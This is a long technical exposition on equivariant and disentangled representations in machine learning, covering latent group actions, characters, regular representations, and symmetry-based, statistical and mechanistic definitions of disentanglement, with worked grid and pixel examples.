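This is a counterexample to the claim in *Neural Fourier Transform* (Koyama, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2023) that any two invertible equivariant encoders must have equivalent linear latent actions. The proof matches the codes of one encoder with the codes of the other and assumes that the matching extends to a linear map. It doesn't here, because the codes of positions 1 and 4 add up to 0.62 times the code of position 0 at frequency 1, but −1.62 times it at frequency 2. With a nonlinear encoder, then, the data don't determine the frequencies, so the designer or the training procedure has to set them.

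### Direct sums, multiplicities and characters

A direct sum places blocks along the diagonal of one large matrix, so each block acts on its own coordinates. The number of times a block appears is its multiplicity. Three copies of the 72° block rotate three two-dimensional vectors by the same angle, but the vectors can have different lengths and starting angles. The extra copies can therefore hold information about content as well as pose.

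Delaney, Dootson and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Cardiac Cyclicity through Phase-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning*, designed a latent space for heart recordings this way. Their group shifts the phase of the heartbeat, which runs round a circle. The latent space has K₀ fixed coordinates and, for each whole number n up to some maximum, cₙ pairs of coordinates that rotate n times per beat. Its dimension is

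K = K₀ + 2(c₁ + c₂ + …).

The choice of n determines how the code can vary over a beat, and cₙ determines how much of the code is given to each kind of variation. Requiring the codes to follow these rotations improved diagnosis compared with a matched model without this requirement.

Two linear actions A and A′ are equivalent if a single invertible matrix F satisfies A′_g = F A_g F⁻¹ for every g. By Maschke's theorem, every linear action of a finite group is equivalent to a direct sum of irreducible representations, and the multiplicities in that sum are unique. The matrices of a learned action are seldom block-diagonal, however, because the network's coordinates mix the irreducible components.

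The character sees through the mixing. It is the function χ(g) = trace of A_g, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A change of coordinates leaves the trace alone, and the trace of a direct sum is the sum of the blocks' traces. Over the complex numbers, an irreducible representation with character χ_k has multiplicity

(1/|G|) Σ χ_k(g)* χ(g),

where the sum runs over the group, |G| is the number of group elements and the star means complex conjugate. Two linear actions of a finite group are equivalent exactly when their characters are equal.

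Koyama and colleagues used characters to find out which frequencies a network had learned. Each signal had 128 samples on a distorted time axis and combined five strong frequencies with two weak ones, while the latent space had room for only five frequencies. The researchers recovered exactly the five strong ones. Across 100 other random sets of frequencies, the false-negative rate was 3.5% and the false-positive rate was 2.2%. An ordinary Fourier transform can't recover these frequencies, because the distortion spreads each one over many others.

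Blocks can also be seen directly in plots of the learned codes. *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) splits these codes into the irreducible representations of D4, the group of eight symmetries of a square. The plotted two-dimensional blocks show clear circles, which match the rotations of the joints in the pictured scene.

### Three pixels

A ring of three pixels is small enough to take apart completely. One shift sends (x₀, x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₀, x₁), so its matrix is

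```
      0  0  1
S  =  1  0  0
      0  1  0
```

Write ω for e^(2πi/3), so that ω³ = 1. The Fourier transform of the image consists of three numbers,

X_k = x₀ + ω⁻ᵏx₁ + ω⁻²ᵏx₂, for k = 0, 1, 2.

Substituting the shifted image gives

x₂ + ω⁻ᵏx₀ + ω⁻²ᵏx₁ = ω⁻ᵏX_k,

so a shift multiplies each X_k by its own number. If F is the matrix that computes the three X_k from the pixels, then F S F⁻¹ is diagonal, with entries 1, ω⁻¹ and ω⁻². These are the three irreducible representations of C3, once each.

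In real coordinates, the image splits into its total brightness, which shifts don't change, and a two-dimensional vector, which each shift rotates clockwise by 120°. The image (3, 1, 2) has brightness 6 and a vector of length √3 at an angle of 30°. After one shift, the image is (2, 3, 1), and the vector has the same length but an angle of −90°.

The three pixels carry the regular representation of C3, in which the group permutes coordinates labelled by its own elements. We can find its blocks from characters, without a Fourier transform. S and S² have only zeros on their diagonals, so the character is 3 at the identity and 0 elsewhere. The multiplicity formula then gives 3/3 = 1 for each frequency, so each appears exactly once.

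The same calculation works for any finite group, because only the identity leaves any label in place. Each irreducible representation appears in the regular representation as many times as it has dimensions (again over the complex numbers). For example, the irreducible representations of D3, the group of six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, are the trivial representation, a "sign" representation that is −1 for flips, and a two-dimensional one. The regular representation contains the first two once each and the third twice, which accounts for 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 dimensions.

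### Invertible linear encoders have no choice

Suppose that the encoder is an invertible matrix W and that the group acts on the data through matrices D_g. Equivariance says that W D_g x = A_g W x for every x, so

A_g = W D_g W⁻¹.

The latent action is the data action in different coordinates, so it has the same character and contains each irreducible representation with the same multiplicity. The designer can choose the coordinates but can't change which irreducible representations appear or how many times each one does.

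Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, used this fact to choose a latent action for images. If a transformation returns an image to its start after K steps, and each of the N pixels is away from its original position at every step before then, its character is N at the identity and 0 elsewhere. If K divides N, the latent action must therefore be N/K copies of the regular representation of C_K. The resulting matrix, which they call the shift operator, is a distributed operator because it can change every coordinate of the code. A diagonal version with complex entries is equivalent and takes only N multiplications to apply.

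A pixel fixed by the rotations changes the multiplicities slightly. Quarter turns of a 5 by 5 grid fix the central cell, so the character is 25 at the identity and 1 at the other three elements. The multiplicity formula gives seven copies of the trivial representation and six of each of the others.

Characters also rule out some designs. For example, if two rings of three pixels shift together, a designer might want to put the pose in one clock hand and everything else in four fixed coordinates. The latent matrix for one shift would then have trace −1 + 4 = 3, but the trace on the data is 0, so no invertible linear encoder can produce this action. The data contain two clock hands, one for each ring. The angle between them doesn't change under a shift, so it would make a good fixed coordinate, but it isn't a linear function of the pixels.

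A nonlinear encoder could compute that angle, at least for images in which both hands have non-zero length. It can also change frequencies. Squaring a complex code turns frequency 1 into frequency 2, because (ωz)² = ω²z². No linear map can do this, since by Schur's lemma a linear equivariant map between two irreducible representations is either invertible or zero.

Equivariance restricts even nonlinear encoders. *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory* (2024) shows that in equivariant networks information flows from lower frequencies to higher resonant ones but not back. In C4, for example, a code at frequency 2 returns to its starting value after two steps, so any equivariant function of it must too. A non-zero code at frequency 1 takes four steps to return, so an equivariant network can't produce one from a frequency-2 code alone.

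### A linear action for any finite group

Every action of a finite group has a linear version, however nonlinear the original is. Take any function h that turns an input into m numbers, and let the code of x be the list of h(g⁻¹x) for every group element g:

f(x)_g = h(g⁻¹x).

If k transforms the input, then

f(k·x)_g = h(g⁻¹k·x) = h((k⁻¹g)⁻¹x) = f(x)_{k⁻¹g}.

Transforming the input by k moves the entry at k⁻¹g to g. This only rearranges the list, so a permutation matrix can do it. The latent action is m copies of the regular representation, and the code has m|G| dimensions. The code keeps all the information in x if h does, because h(x) is one of its entries.

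The construction can also produce an equivariant encoder from an h that is not equivariant under any latent action. On the ring of four pixels, the encoder that outputs only the first pixel is one such h. Listing its output for all four shifts gives the whole image.

The number of dimensions grows with the size of the group. The cube has 24 rotations, so ten numbers per rotation make 240 dimensions. Ten objects have 3,628,800 orderings, which makes even one number per ordering impractical. Smaller linear actions often exist, though. For the disc's 25 shifts, the regular representation has 25 dimensions, while the clock-hand code needs only four.

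### Regular representations in trained networks

The previous section mentioned a theorem from *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* about copies of the regular representation in large latent spaces. The paper also covers encoders that are only approximately equivariant. Let ε be the largest equivariance error, and let σ be the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the codes of one orbit. (σ is zero when those codes are linearly dependent and small when they nearly are.) On the span of those codes, the latent matrices differ from an exact copy of the regular representation by at most

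ε√|G| / σ.

For a group of four elements and an error of 0.01, the bound is 0.04 if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.01, the bound is 2, which is useless because any two orthogonal matrices differ by at most 2.

The theorem guarantees only that σ is above zero. It applies to networks built from analytic functions (very smooth ones, such as tanh) and inputs whose transformed copies are all different. Either the codes of an orbit are linearly dependent for every setting of the weights, or they are almost surely independent after gradient descent from a random start. A few random vectors in a large space are typically independent too, so this result alone is weak evidence that a network uses the structure.

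In one experiment, training an encoder for invariance reduced the pose information in its codes but did not remove it. The encoder was trained to give a digit the same code after every quarter turn, but small differences between the codes remained. A linear classifier trained on those differences identified the rotation 60.6% of the time, against 25% by chance.

They also let networks learn the latent matrices, with a penalty for breaking the group law, and counted the blocks over five runs:

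| Group and data | Latent dimensions | Multiplicities found |
|---|---|---|
| C2, swapping two fonts | 8 | 4 trivial and 4 sign in three runs, 5 and 3 in two |
| D3, rotating and flipping digits | 18 | about 3 trivial, 3 sign and 6 two-dimensional |
| C4, quarter turns of photographs | 16 | 4 of each in three runs, uneven in two |

These are close to multiples of the regular representation. However, the starting point explains at least part of the C2 result. When the learned matrix started near the identity, the trivial representation appeared more often than the sign representation, with runs of 6 trivial and 2 sign. In the D3 experiment, the eigenvalues spread out evenly from an uneven start, which is evidence against this explanation.

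Fixing the latent action to copies of the regular representation helped on some benchmarks. In one task, networks read two side-by-side digits, each transformed by its own random symmetry of the square. Average accuracy over three runs was 86.8% with the regular representation, 83.8% with the smaller action that permutes the square's corners, 81.9% with the trivial action and 80.0% for a plain convolutional network. On three-dimensional scans of organs, where orientation helps to identify the organ, accuracy was only 64.2% with the regular representation, compared with 92.0% for a plain network. Most of that loss probably comes from training on rotated copies, since a plain network trained on them scored 63.2%.

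### Compact groups

A continuous group has infinitely many elements, so the list of h(g⁻¹x) is infinitely long. Compact groups, such as the rotations of the plane or of space, are still manageable because each of their irreducible representations has finitely many dimensions (*Random action of compact Lie groups and minimax estimation*, 2011). Roughly, a group is compact if its elements don't extend to infinity in any direction, so finite groups are compact too.

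If the group is compact, a designer can also restrict the choice to orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, without losing generality. The proof replaces the dot product of two codes u and v with the average of A_g u · A_g v over the whole group. Applying any A_k to both codes only reorders the terms of the average, so the new product doesn't change. In coordinates where the new product is the ordinary dot product, every latent matrix is therefore orthogonal.

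For rotations of the plane by an angle θ, the blocks are a fixed coordinate and the rotations by nθ. Here n must be a whole number because a full turn has to be the identity. Rotations of space have one block for each l = 0, 1, 2, …, with 2l + 1 dimensions. The block for l = 1 is an ordinary three-dimensional vector.

Koyama and colleagues proved that a compact group has a non-trivial linear latent action exactly when the data have a non-trivial similarity score that doesn't change when the same group element transforms both inputs. Averaging a similarity score over the group usually produces such a score. The latent space in the proof can be infinite-dimensional, so in practice the designer keeps a limited number of blocks. To predict new views of solid objects, Koyama and colleagues kept every block up to l = 8, which takes 1 + 3 + … + 17 = 81 dimensions per copy. When they decoded one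 block at a time, they found that the l = 0 block held properties that rotation doesn't change, such as colour, and the l = 1 block held the orientation. Higher blocks held symmetries of shape, with l = 3 showing triangle-like forms. In a separate test on rotated digits, higher frequencies generally helped a classifier transfer to other kinds of image, but too many led to overfitting.

Irreducible blocks also have a statistical advantage. Cohen and Welling proved that the coordinates of a code are uncorrelated if the code is split into irreducible blocks that are all different and every rotation of the object is equally likely. Two blocks that rotate at the same frequency turn together, so their coordinates are correlated. Real data break the assumption about rotations. As Cohen and Welling point out, photographs show far more upright faces than upside-down ones.

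### Shifts along an unbounded line

Orthogonal matrices are a poor choice for representing shifts along an infinite line, which form a non-compact group. These matrices keep every code on an orbit at the same length, so the codes for infinitely many positions lie in a bounded region, and some of them are arbitrarily close together.

The natural latent action adds the shift λ to a coordinate z. Addition is not linear, but it becomes linear with one extra coordinate that always equals 1:

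```
1  λ     z       z + λ
0  1  ×  1   =     1
```

Multiplying the matrices for λ and μ gives the matrix for λ + μ, so the group law holds. The same construction represents shifts in n dimensions as (n + 1) × (n + 1) matrices.

This action does not split into irreducible blocks, because the matrices map only one line to itself, the line of codes (z, 0), which leaves no line to serve as the second block. Koyama and colleagues list finite-dimensional representations of all locally compact commutative groups as splitting completely, but this one is an exception. A one-dimensional action, z → e^λ z, also exists, but its codes grow exponentially, so a shift of 20 units multiplies the code by about 485 million.

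### A latent space made of poses and contents

A designer can also give up linearity and use the group itself as part of the latent space. Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition*, encode each input as a pair (c, p), where c is its content and p is a group element that gives its pose. A transformation g acts by

g·(c, p) = (c, gp).

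They assume that the action on the data is free, meaning that only the identity leaves any input unchanged. An exact code of this form then always exists. If we choose one reference input s on each orbit, every input x on that orbit equals p·s for exactly one p, because if p·s = q·s, then q⁻¹p leaves s unchanged and must be the identity. The code of x is its orbit together with the pose p. Transforming x by g gives gp·s, so the pose becomes gp, as required.

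Suppose another equivariant encoder gives the reference input s of some orbit the pose q. By equivariance, it must give p·s the pose pq. Two such encoders can therefore differ only in how they label the orbits and in which pose of each object counts as zero.

The code can be very compact. Rotations of space need only three numbers, which the exponential map turns into a rotation matrix. Marchetti and colleagues compared this design with three others on images of rotating chairs. They applied a sequence of rotations to a code and checked whether the result was closer to the code of the correct image than to 32 randomly chosen codes:

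| Latent action | 1 rotation | 10 rotations | 20 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose and content | 98% | 94% | 94% |
| Rotation of a three-dimensional vector | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| Rotation of a three-dimensional grid of features | 98% | 91% | 82% |
| Neural network trained with the encoder | 98% | 88% | 78% |

The neural network's errors accumulated because it wasn't constrained to satisfy the group law. The grid's did too, because rotating a grid means interpolating between its points, and interpolated rotations compose only approximately. The other two actions were stable over long sequences, but the single vector performed worse from the start. Marchetti and colleagues explain that rotating a vector about its own axis leaves it unchanged, so a single vector can't represent a complete orientation.

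The three-dimensional space has this weakness, but linear actions on larger spaces can avoid it. Two non-parallel vectors determine a rotation completely, and they take six dimensions. The pose in Marchetti and colleagues' own design is a 3 by 3 matrix, and multiplying it by a rotation rotates each of its three columns. The action on the pose is therefore three copies of the same linear action, with the codes restricted to rotation matrices.

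The restriction has a drawback when objects are symmetric. A plain round stool looks the same after a turn about its axis, so its code would have to stay the same too. No pose p can be that code, because gp = p only when g is the identity. A linear latent space can represent the stool by setting some blocks of its code to zero.

### Which action for which group

The table gives a reasonable starting point for each case. With a linear action, the designer can add coordinates that the action leaves fixed, or more copies of the blocks, to hold the content.

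| Case | Latent action | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible linear encoder, any group | The data action in new coordinates | Same as the data |
| Cyclic group C_N | Rotation blocks whose frequencies have no common factor with N | 2 for most blocks |
| Other small finite group | Copies of the regular representation | \|G\| per copy |
| Large finite group | A few irreducible representations that keep the codes distinct | Sum of the blocks |
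| Rotations of the plane | Rotation blocks with whole-number frequencies, including 1 | 2 per block |
| Rotations of space | At least two copies of the three-dimensional block | 6 or more |
| Shifts on an unbounded line | Addition, with one extra coordinate equal to 1 | 2 |
| Known group, no symmetric inputs | Pose and content | Those of the group, plus content |

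## Disentanglement as a restricted case of equivariance

In the clock-hand code, a horizontal shift turns only the column hand and a vertical shift turns only the row hand. Equivariance alone doesn't require this separation, which Higgins and colleagues made their definition of disentanglement. They wanted it because a model for a later task can ignore the parts of a code that it doesn't need and combine values from different parts in new ways.

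### Three conditions

Suppose that a direct product G = G₁ × … × Gₙ acts on the world states, and that f maps each state w to its code. The code is disentangled with respect to this decomposition of G if it meets three conditions:

1. The group acts on the latent space Z.
2. The map f is equivariant, so f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every group element g and every state w.
3. Z splits into subspaces Z₁, …, Zₙ, and each factor of the group changes only its own subspace:

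(g₁, …, gₙ)·(z₁, …, zₙ) = (g₁·z₁, …, gₙ·zₙ).

The first two conditions are ordinary equivariance, so only the splitting condition adds a restriction. "Splits" means that every point of Z can be written in exactly one way as a sum of one vector from each subspace.

*Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with two factors, splitting adds the requirement that the Z₁ part of the code be equivariant to G₁ and invariant to G₂, and that the Z₂ part be equivariant to G₂ and invariant to G₁. By the same reasoning, n factors give n equivariance requirements and n(n − 1) invariance requirements. A grid world whose factors are column, row and colour therefore has three equivariance requirements and six invariance requirements.

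Under this definition, a subspace can have any number of dimensions, it need not line up with the network's coordinates, and the action on it can be nonlinear. If G has only one factor, the splitting condition is trivially satisfied, so every equivariant code is disentangled.

### Linear actions and mixed blocks

When the latent action is linear, the splitting condition means that, in suitable coordinates, the matrix for (g₁, g₂) is block diagonal, with one block that depends only on g₁ and another that depends only on g₂. Higgins and colleagues call such a code linearly disentangled, and they expect an agent that uses one to learn the effects of its actions much more efficiently.

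Irreducible representations also provide a test for disentanglement. Over the complex numbers, each irreducible representation of G₁ × G₂ is a tensor product ρ₁ ⊗ ρ₂, where ρ₁ is an irreducible representation of G₁ and ρ₂ is one of G₂. Replacing each entry a of ρ₁(g₁) with the block aρ₂(g₂) gives its matrix. For cyclic groups, both matrices are single numbers, and the tensor product multiplies them. A linear action of a finite group G₁ × G₂ is disentangled exactly when every irreducible representation ρ₁ ⊗ ρ₂ in its decomposition has at most one non-trivial factor.

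We call a block mixed if both of its factors are non-trivial. A mixed block can't belong to Z₁, because G₂ changes it, and it can't belong to Z₂, because G₁ changes it. Since it is irreducible, it can't be divided between them either. If there are no mixed blocks, we can put the blocks that G₁ changes in Z₁ and the blocks that G₂ changes in Z₂. Blocks that neither group changes can go in either subspace.

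The same condition can be checked without finding any blocks. A linear action is disentangled exactly when

(A_g − I)(A_k − I) = 0 for every g in G₁ and every k in G₂.

Multiplying out (A_g − I)(A_k − I) = 0 gives A_gk = A_g + A_k − I, so the change that g and k make together is the sum of the changes they make separately. On a mixed block, (A_g − I)(A_k − I) equals (ρ₁(g) − I) ⊗ (ρ₂(k) − I), which is non-zero for some g and k.

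Higgins and colleagues' own example is the clock-hand code for an N by N grid, with a third hand for the object's colour, which can take N values. From here on, x and y are the object's column and row, and c is its colour. The code for each of the N³ states is

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

A step right, a step up and a change of colour each rotate a different block of the code and leave the other blocks fixed. Only one factor of the group therefore acts non-trivially on each block, so the code is linearly disentangled.

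Higgins and colleagues trained Burgess and colleagues' CCI-VAE on this world. It learned the cruder code that loses the wraparound, roughly (λ₁x, λ₂y, λ₃c) for constants λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. The action on this code is a translation, since a step to the right adds λ₁ to the first coordinate. On a grid with five columns, five of these translations add 5λ₁ instead of giving the identity, so the translations are not an action of C5. Higgins and colleagues still count the result as an acceptable approximation to a disentangled code.

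### Equivariant but not disentangled

The restriction does exclude some informative codes. On the 5 by 5 grid without colours, let ω = e^(2πi/5) and take the code

f(x, y) = (ω^(x+y), ω^(x−y)).

This is also a pair of clock hands, but one shows the sum of the coordinates, s = x + y, and the other shows the difference, d = x − y, both modulo 5. No two positions share a code, because s and d determine both coordinates. Modulo 5, x = 3(s + d) and y = 3(s − d), since 3 × 2 leaves remainder 1 on division by 5.

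The code is linearly equivariant too. A step to the right multiplies both numbers by ω, and a step up multiplies the first by ω and the second by ω⁻¹. For example, a disc at (3, 1) has hands at 288° and 144°. A step to the right takes it to (4, 1), where the hands are at 0° and 216°, so both have turned by 72°.

The horizontal shift therefore changes both hands, but there might be some other way to split the latent space that works. A short argument rules this out:

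1. Suppose that Z splits into Z₁ and Z₂, and that vertical shifts leave the Z₁ part of every code alone.
2. Within a column, all five codes then have the same Z₁ part, so that part equals the average of the five.
3. Taking the Z₁ part is a linear operation, so this average is the Z₁ part of the average code. The average code is (0, 0), because five equally spaced points on a circle sum to zero.
4. The Z₁ part of every code is therefore zero. Averaging over a row instead of a column shows that the Z₂ part is zero as well.
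5. Every code would then be zero, but none of them is.

The argument doesn't use the linearity of the latent action, so it also applies to nonlinear actions. It does rely on Z₁ and Z₂ being linear subspaces. If Z were a plain set whose points could be relabelled as pairs in any way, every injective code of the grid would count as disentangled, since we could label each code with the column and row it came from.

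The sum-and-difference code is nevertheless disentangled for another decomposition of the same group. One factor is the five shifts of the form (a, a), and the other is the five shifts of the form (a, −a). The two subgroups share only the identity and together generate all 25 shifts, so C5 × C5 is their direct product. The shift (1, 1) adds 2 to the sum and nothing to the difference, so it turns only the first hand, and (1, −1) turns only the second. The ordinary clock-hand code is not disentangled for this decomposition, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) each turn both of its hands.

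(An odd grid size is necessary here. On a 4 by 4 grid, the positions (0, 0) and (2, 2) have the same sum and the same difference, so the code would merge them.)

### Counting the blocks of an image

For whole images, unlike the position of a single disc, most blocks are mixed. For example, the shifts that wrap round a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, form the group C28 × C28. This group has 784 elements and permutes the 784 pixels, and only the identity leaves any pixel in place. The pixels therefore carry the regular representation, which contains each irreducible representation once.

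Each block is one coefficient of the image's two-dimensional Fourier transform, indexed by a pair of frequencies (j, k), each between 0 and 27. Shifting the image a steps right and b steps up multiplies the coefficient by e^(2πi(ja+kb)/28), with a suitable choice of sign in the transform.

| Frequencies | Shifts that change the block | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| j = 0, k = 0 | none | 1 |
| j ≠ 0, k = 0 | horizontal | 27 |
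| j = 0, k ≠ 0 | vertical | 27 |
| j ≠ 0, k ≠ 0 | both | 27 × 27 = 729 |

Only 55 of the 784 blocks are unmixed. Bouchacourt and colleagues showed that with an invertible linear encoder, the latent action has the same blocks as the action on the data. The other 729 blocks therefore stay mixed, and no invertible linear encoder can disentangle horizontal from vertical shifts. Comparing traces proves this more quickly. Disentanglement would require A_gk = A_g + A_k − I, and the traces would have to satisfy the same equation. They don't, because the matrices for a step right, a step up and the two together all have trace 0, while the identity has trace 784.

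A linear encoder can still disentangle the shifts if it discards the mixed blocks. The remaining blocks are equivalent to the total brightness of each column and each row. Only 55 of these 56 totals are independent, because the column totals and the row totals have the same sum. The clock hands are the coefficients at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The totals are enough to locate a single disc, but not two. Discs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same totals as discs at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the encoder gives both images the same output.

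Whether the mixed blocks are a defect depends on the definition of disentangling. *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups* defined disentangling by symmetry four years before Higgins and colleagues did. It argues that two coordinates are not separate parts of the data if a symmetry transformation mixes them, and that the elementary parts are the irreducible blocks. A block may respond to more than one factor of the group. By this definition, the Fourier transform disentangles the image completely, even with its mixed blocks, and the sum-and-difference code is as good as the clock hands.

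### Dependence on the decomposition

A group does not come with a preferred decomposition. For example, C5 × C5 has six subgroups with five elements and is the direct product of any two of them, which gives 15 decompositions. The horizontal and vertical shifts are one such pair, and the group's addition table does not distinguish it from the other 14.

Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that some decompositions of their coloured grid world mix colour with position, and call these possible but not natural. They assume that a useful decomposition is given, and suggest that an agent could find one by acting in the world and noticing what stays the same. For example, gravity distinguishes vertical movements from horizontal ones.

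They also see an advantage in the freedom to choose the decomposition. If the colour shifts are one factor and all the position shifts are another, a code may mix columns with rows as long as it keeps colour separate. The sum-and-difference code with a separate colour hand is then disentangled. A coarse decomposition like this may be all a task needs, since an agent looking for a forest doesn't have to track each tree.

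A finer decomposition is harder to satisfy and can be less useful. Consider a ring of six positions, numbered t = 0 to 5. The group C6 is the direct product C2 × C3, because the remainders of t on division by 2 and by 3 together determine t. Three steps change only the first remainder, and two steps change only the second. A single clock hand that turns by 60° per step is perfectly good for C6 as one factor, but it is entangled for C2 × C3, because both three steps and two steps turn it. The code

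((−1)^t, e^(2πit/3))

is linearly disentangled for C2 × C3. However, it puts neighbouring positions at a distance of √7, or about 2.65, which is further apart than positions two steps apart (1.73) or on opposite sides of the ring (2). A network that relied on nearby positions having similar codes would do badly with it.

Higgins and colleagues mistakenly illustrate the same possibility with N = 4. C4 and C2 × C2 are different groups, because a single step in C4 takes four repetitions to return to the start, while every element of C2 × C2 returns after at most two. A cyclic group C_N splits exactly when N is the product of two numbers above 1 with no common factor, so it splits for N = 6, 10 or 12 but not for N = 4, 8 or 9.

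Observing the effects of actions doesn't always reveal how many factors of variation a world has. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compare a 2 by 3 grid that wraps round, where an agent can move one step along either axis, with a ring of six cells, where it can move two steps or three. Each move on the grid has an exact counterpart on the ring, so the same code suits both and the agent can't tell which world it is in, even though the grid has two factors and the ring has one. Their algorithm rules out the ring with an extra assumption about the available actions.

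Rotations of a solid object have the opposite problem, since their group, SO(3), has no decomposition. Rotations about the x, y and z axes can't each have their own subspace. They form three subgroups that together generate SO(3), and any two of these share only the identity, but elements of different factors of a direct product must commute, and rotations about different axes generally don't. No other choice of subgroups works either, because SO(3) is a simple group and so has no nontrivial proper subgroup that could be a factor. All rotations therefore have to share a single subspace. That subspace can still be separate from the one for colour, since SO(3) and the colour shifts form a direct product.

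Higgins and colleagues regard this as a clarification because it explains in advance why attempts to separate the three axes must fail. Bouchacourt and colleagues, who consider it a limitation, propose a looser definition that lets latent operators change the whole code and also covers subgroups that don't commute.

### Ruling out empty codes

An encoder that maps every input to the same code meets all three conditions, so Dang-Nhu and colleagues also require the encoder to be injective. In *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) found the same problem and considered two ways to fix it.

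One way to rule out the trivial action is to require a faithful latent action, meaning that different group elements always act differently on the latent space. This doesn't guarantee an informative code. Suppose the shifts of the disc turn two clock hands as usual, and every image gets a code in which both hands have length zero. The action is faithful and the code is equivariant, but the code contains no information about the image.

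The other option is to require that some function can recover the factors from the code. This condition is stronger and excludes the zero code. It is slightly weaker than Dang-Nhu and colleagues' requirement, because it lets an encoder give the same code to two images that differ only in something that isn't a factor, such as camera noise. This makes it the better choice for noisy data, since few people would want a code that preserves every detail of the noise.

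### The phrase "special case of equivariance"

Bouchacourt and colleagues wrote in an appendix on group theory that disentanglement "can be viewed as a special case of equivariance" in which the transformation of the code is restricted to a subspace. They credited the observation to Higgins and colleagues. In a footnote to *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) apply the same idea to methods, describing disentanglement methods as special cases of methods that learn an encoder together with a latent operator.

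Disentanglement, as Higgins and colleagues define it, is by definition a special case of equivariance, because equivariance is one of the conditions. The sum-and-difference code shows that a code can be equivariant without being disentangled. The phrase "restricted to a subspace" applies only to transformations of a single factor, such as a horizontal shift. A diagonal shift turns both clock hands, even though the code is disentangled.

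Describing disentanglement as a restricted case of equivariance is less accurate for methods. Models such as CCI-VAE train on individual images, without pairs of original and transformed images and without a latent operator. Their codes are sometimes roughly equivariant, but the training does not require this.

Zhang and colleagues accept the link with equivariance but consider groups too narrow. In a data set of rendered shapes, enlarging the largest object should not turn it into the smallest, so changes of size don't form a cyclic group. Similarly, real-world spaces don't wrap round as the grids in some games do. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace groups with more general algebras, mainly monoids, and define a disentangled map as one that is equivariant to the actions of a product of algebras. Taken literally, this definition omits the splitting condition, so the sum-and-difference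 code counts as disentangled. When they apply the definition, they restore the condition by letting each algebra act on its own component of the output.

### Statistical independence

In the older, statistical sense, a code is disentangled if its parts are independent random variables that each capture one factor. This property and equivariance can each hold without the other, because the equation f(g·w) = g·f(w) doesn't involve probabilities.

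Suppose the disc can be anywhere on the grid but is usually on the diagonal where x = y. The two clock hands then usually show the same angle, so they are strongly dependent, but the code is still disentangled in the symmetry sense. *Properties from Mechanisms* has a more physical example, in which balls of different masses start with the same momentum. Heavier balls move more slowly, so mass and speed are correlated, and an encoder with independent outputs can't represent them separately.

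For the converse, suppose that all 25 positions are equally likely. The sum x + y and the difference x − y are then independent, so the sum-and-difference code has independent parts even though it is entangled for horizontal and vertical shifts. The same assumption makes u and v independent in any code that gives each image its own pair (u, v) of whole numbers from 0 to 4. Of the 25! such codes, only 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800 have one number that depends on the column alone and another that depends on the row alone.

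Locatello and colleagues proved a related result for continuous factors in 2019. As Higgins and colleagues report it, unsupervised learning can't produce disentangled codes unless the model or the data supply some additional bias. This difficulty also applies to the symmetry-based definition. Dang-Nhu and colleagues cite a theorem by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues (2019) that nobody can learn a linearly disentangled code from observations alone, because different worlds with different group actions can produce the same images. A learner has to see transitions, each made up of an image, a transformation and the resulting image.

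The statistical sense of disentanglement can be applied to any collection of images, without specifying a group or how to decompose it, but the result depends on how often each combination of factors occurs in the data. Zhang and Sugiyama point out that measures based on mutual information assume a fixed distribution of factors, although the distribution can change between training and use.

The two senses overlap in a special case. Cohen and Welling's theorem, described in the previous section, shows that the coordinates of different irreducible blocks are uncorrelated if every transformation is equally likely. Cohen and Welling concluded that decorrelation and independence are "surrogate objectives for a deeper structural objective such as irreducibility". The theorem supports this only where the data are close to uniform along each orbit, and even there it gives no reason to prefer clock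 hands to sums and differences, since both consist of irreducible blocks.

### Separate mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) define factors by how they act on the observed data. They explicitly reject starting from statistical independence or latent group actions, and note that the three ideas may agree but need not.

Their simplest criterion requires different factors to affect different pixels. Let the function q generate an image from the factors, and let D₁q and D₂q be the changes in the image that small changes in factors 1 and 2 produce. The factors are independent in this sense if

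D₁q • D₂q = 0,

where the dot multiplies the two changes pixel by pixel. A weaker criterion lets the sets of affected pixels overlap as long as neither contains the other, which allows for shadows, reflections and partial occlusion.

The mechanistic criterion and the symmetry-based definition differ on the position of a blurred blob. Moving the blob slightly to the right changes nearly all of its pixels, and so does moving it slightly up. Column and row therefore fail the mechanistic criterion, which is applied pixel by pixel, and the blob's position counts as a single two-dimensional factor. Higgins and colleagues' symmetry-based definition treats column and row as a model case of two factors. Under the mechanistic criterion, two blobs that never overlap count as two factors, one for each blob.

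This stricter view allows Matthes and colleagues to prove a uniqueness theorem. Suppose the true factors affect separate pixels and none of them can be split into smaller pieces that do so. If a learned decoder reproduces the data and has the same number of parts, which also affect separate pixels, then near any given point each part corresponds to one true factor. The theorem requires some smoothness conditions, and further conditions extend the result to the whole latent space. It holds for almost any distribution of the factors, and nobody has to supply a decomposition in advance.

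The criterion's weakness is that it depends on how the data are recorded. If a camera blurs two neighbouring objects into each other, they affect some of the same pixels and no longer count as independent. Matthes and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universal notion of mechanistic independence" and offer a family of criteria instead.

*Properties from Mechanisms* instead uses "mechanism" to mean a rule for how the latent state changes from one moment to the next. Each extra mechanism the designer knows can narrow the choice of encoder, because a function that converts one encoder's codes into another's must commute with all the known mechanisms. For the disc's 25 codes, 5⁵ × 5! = 375,000 functions commute with a step to the right, but only 25 of them also commute with a step up.

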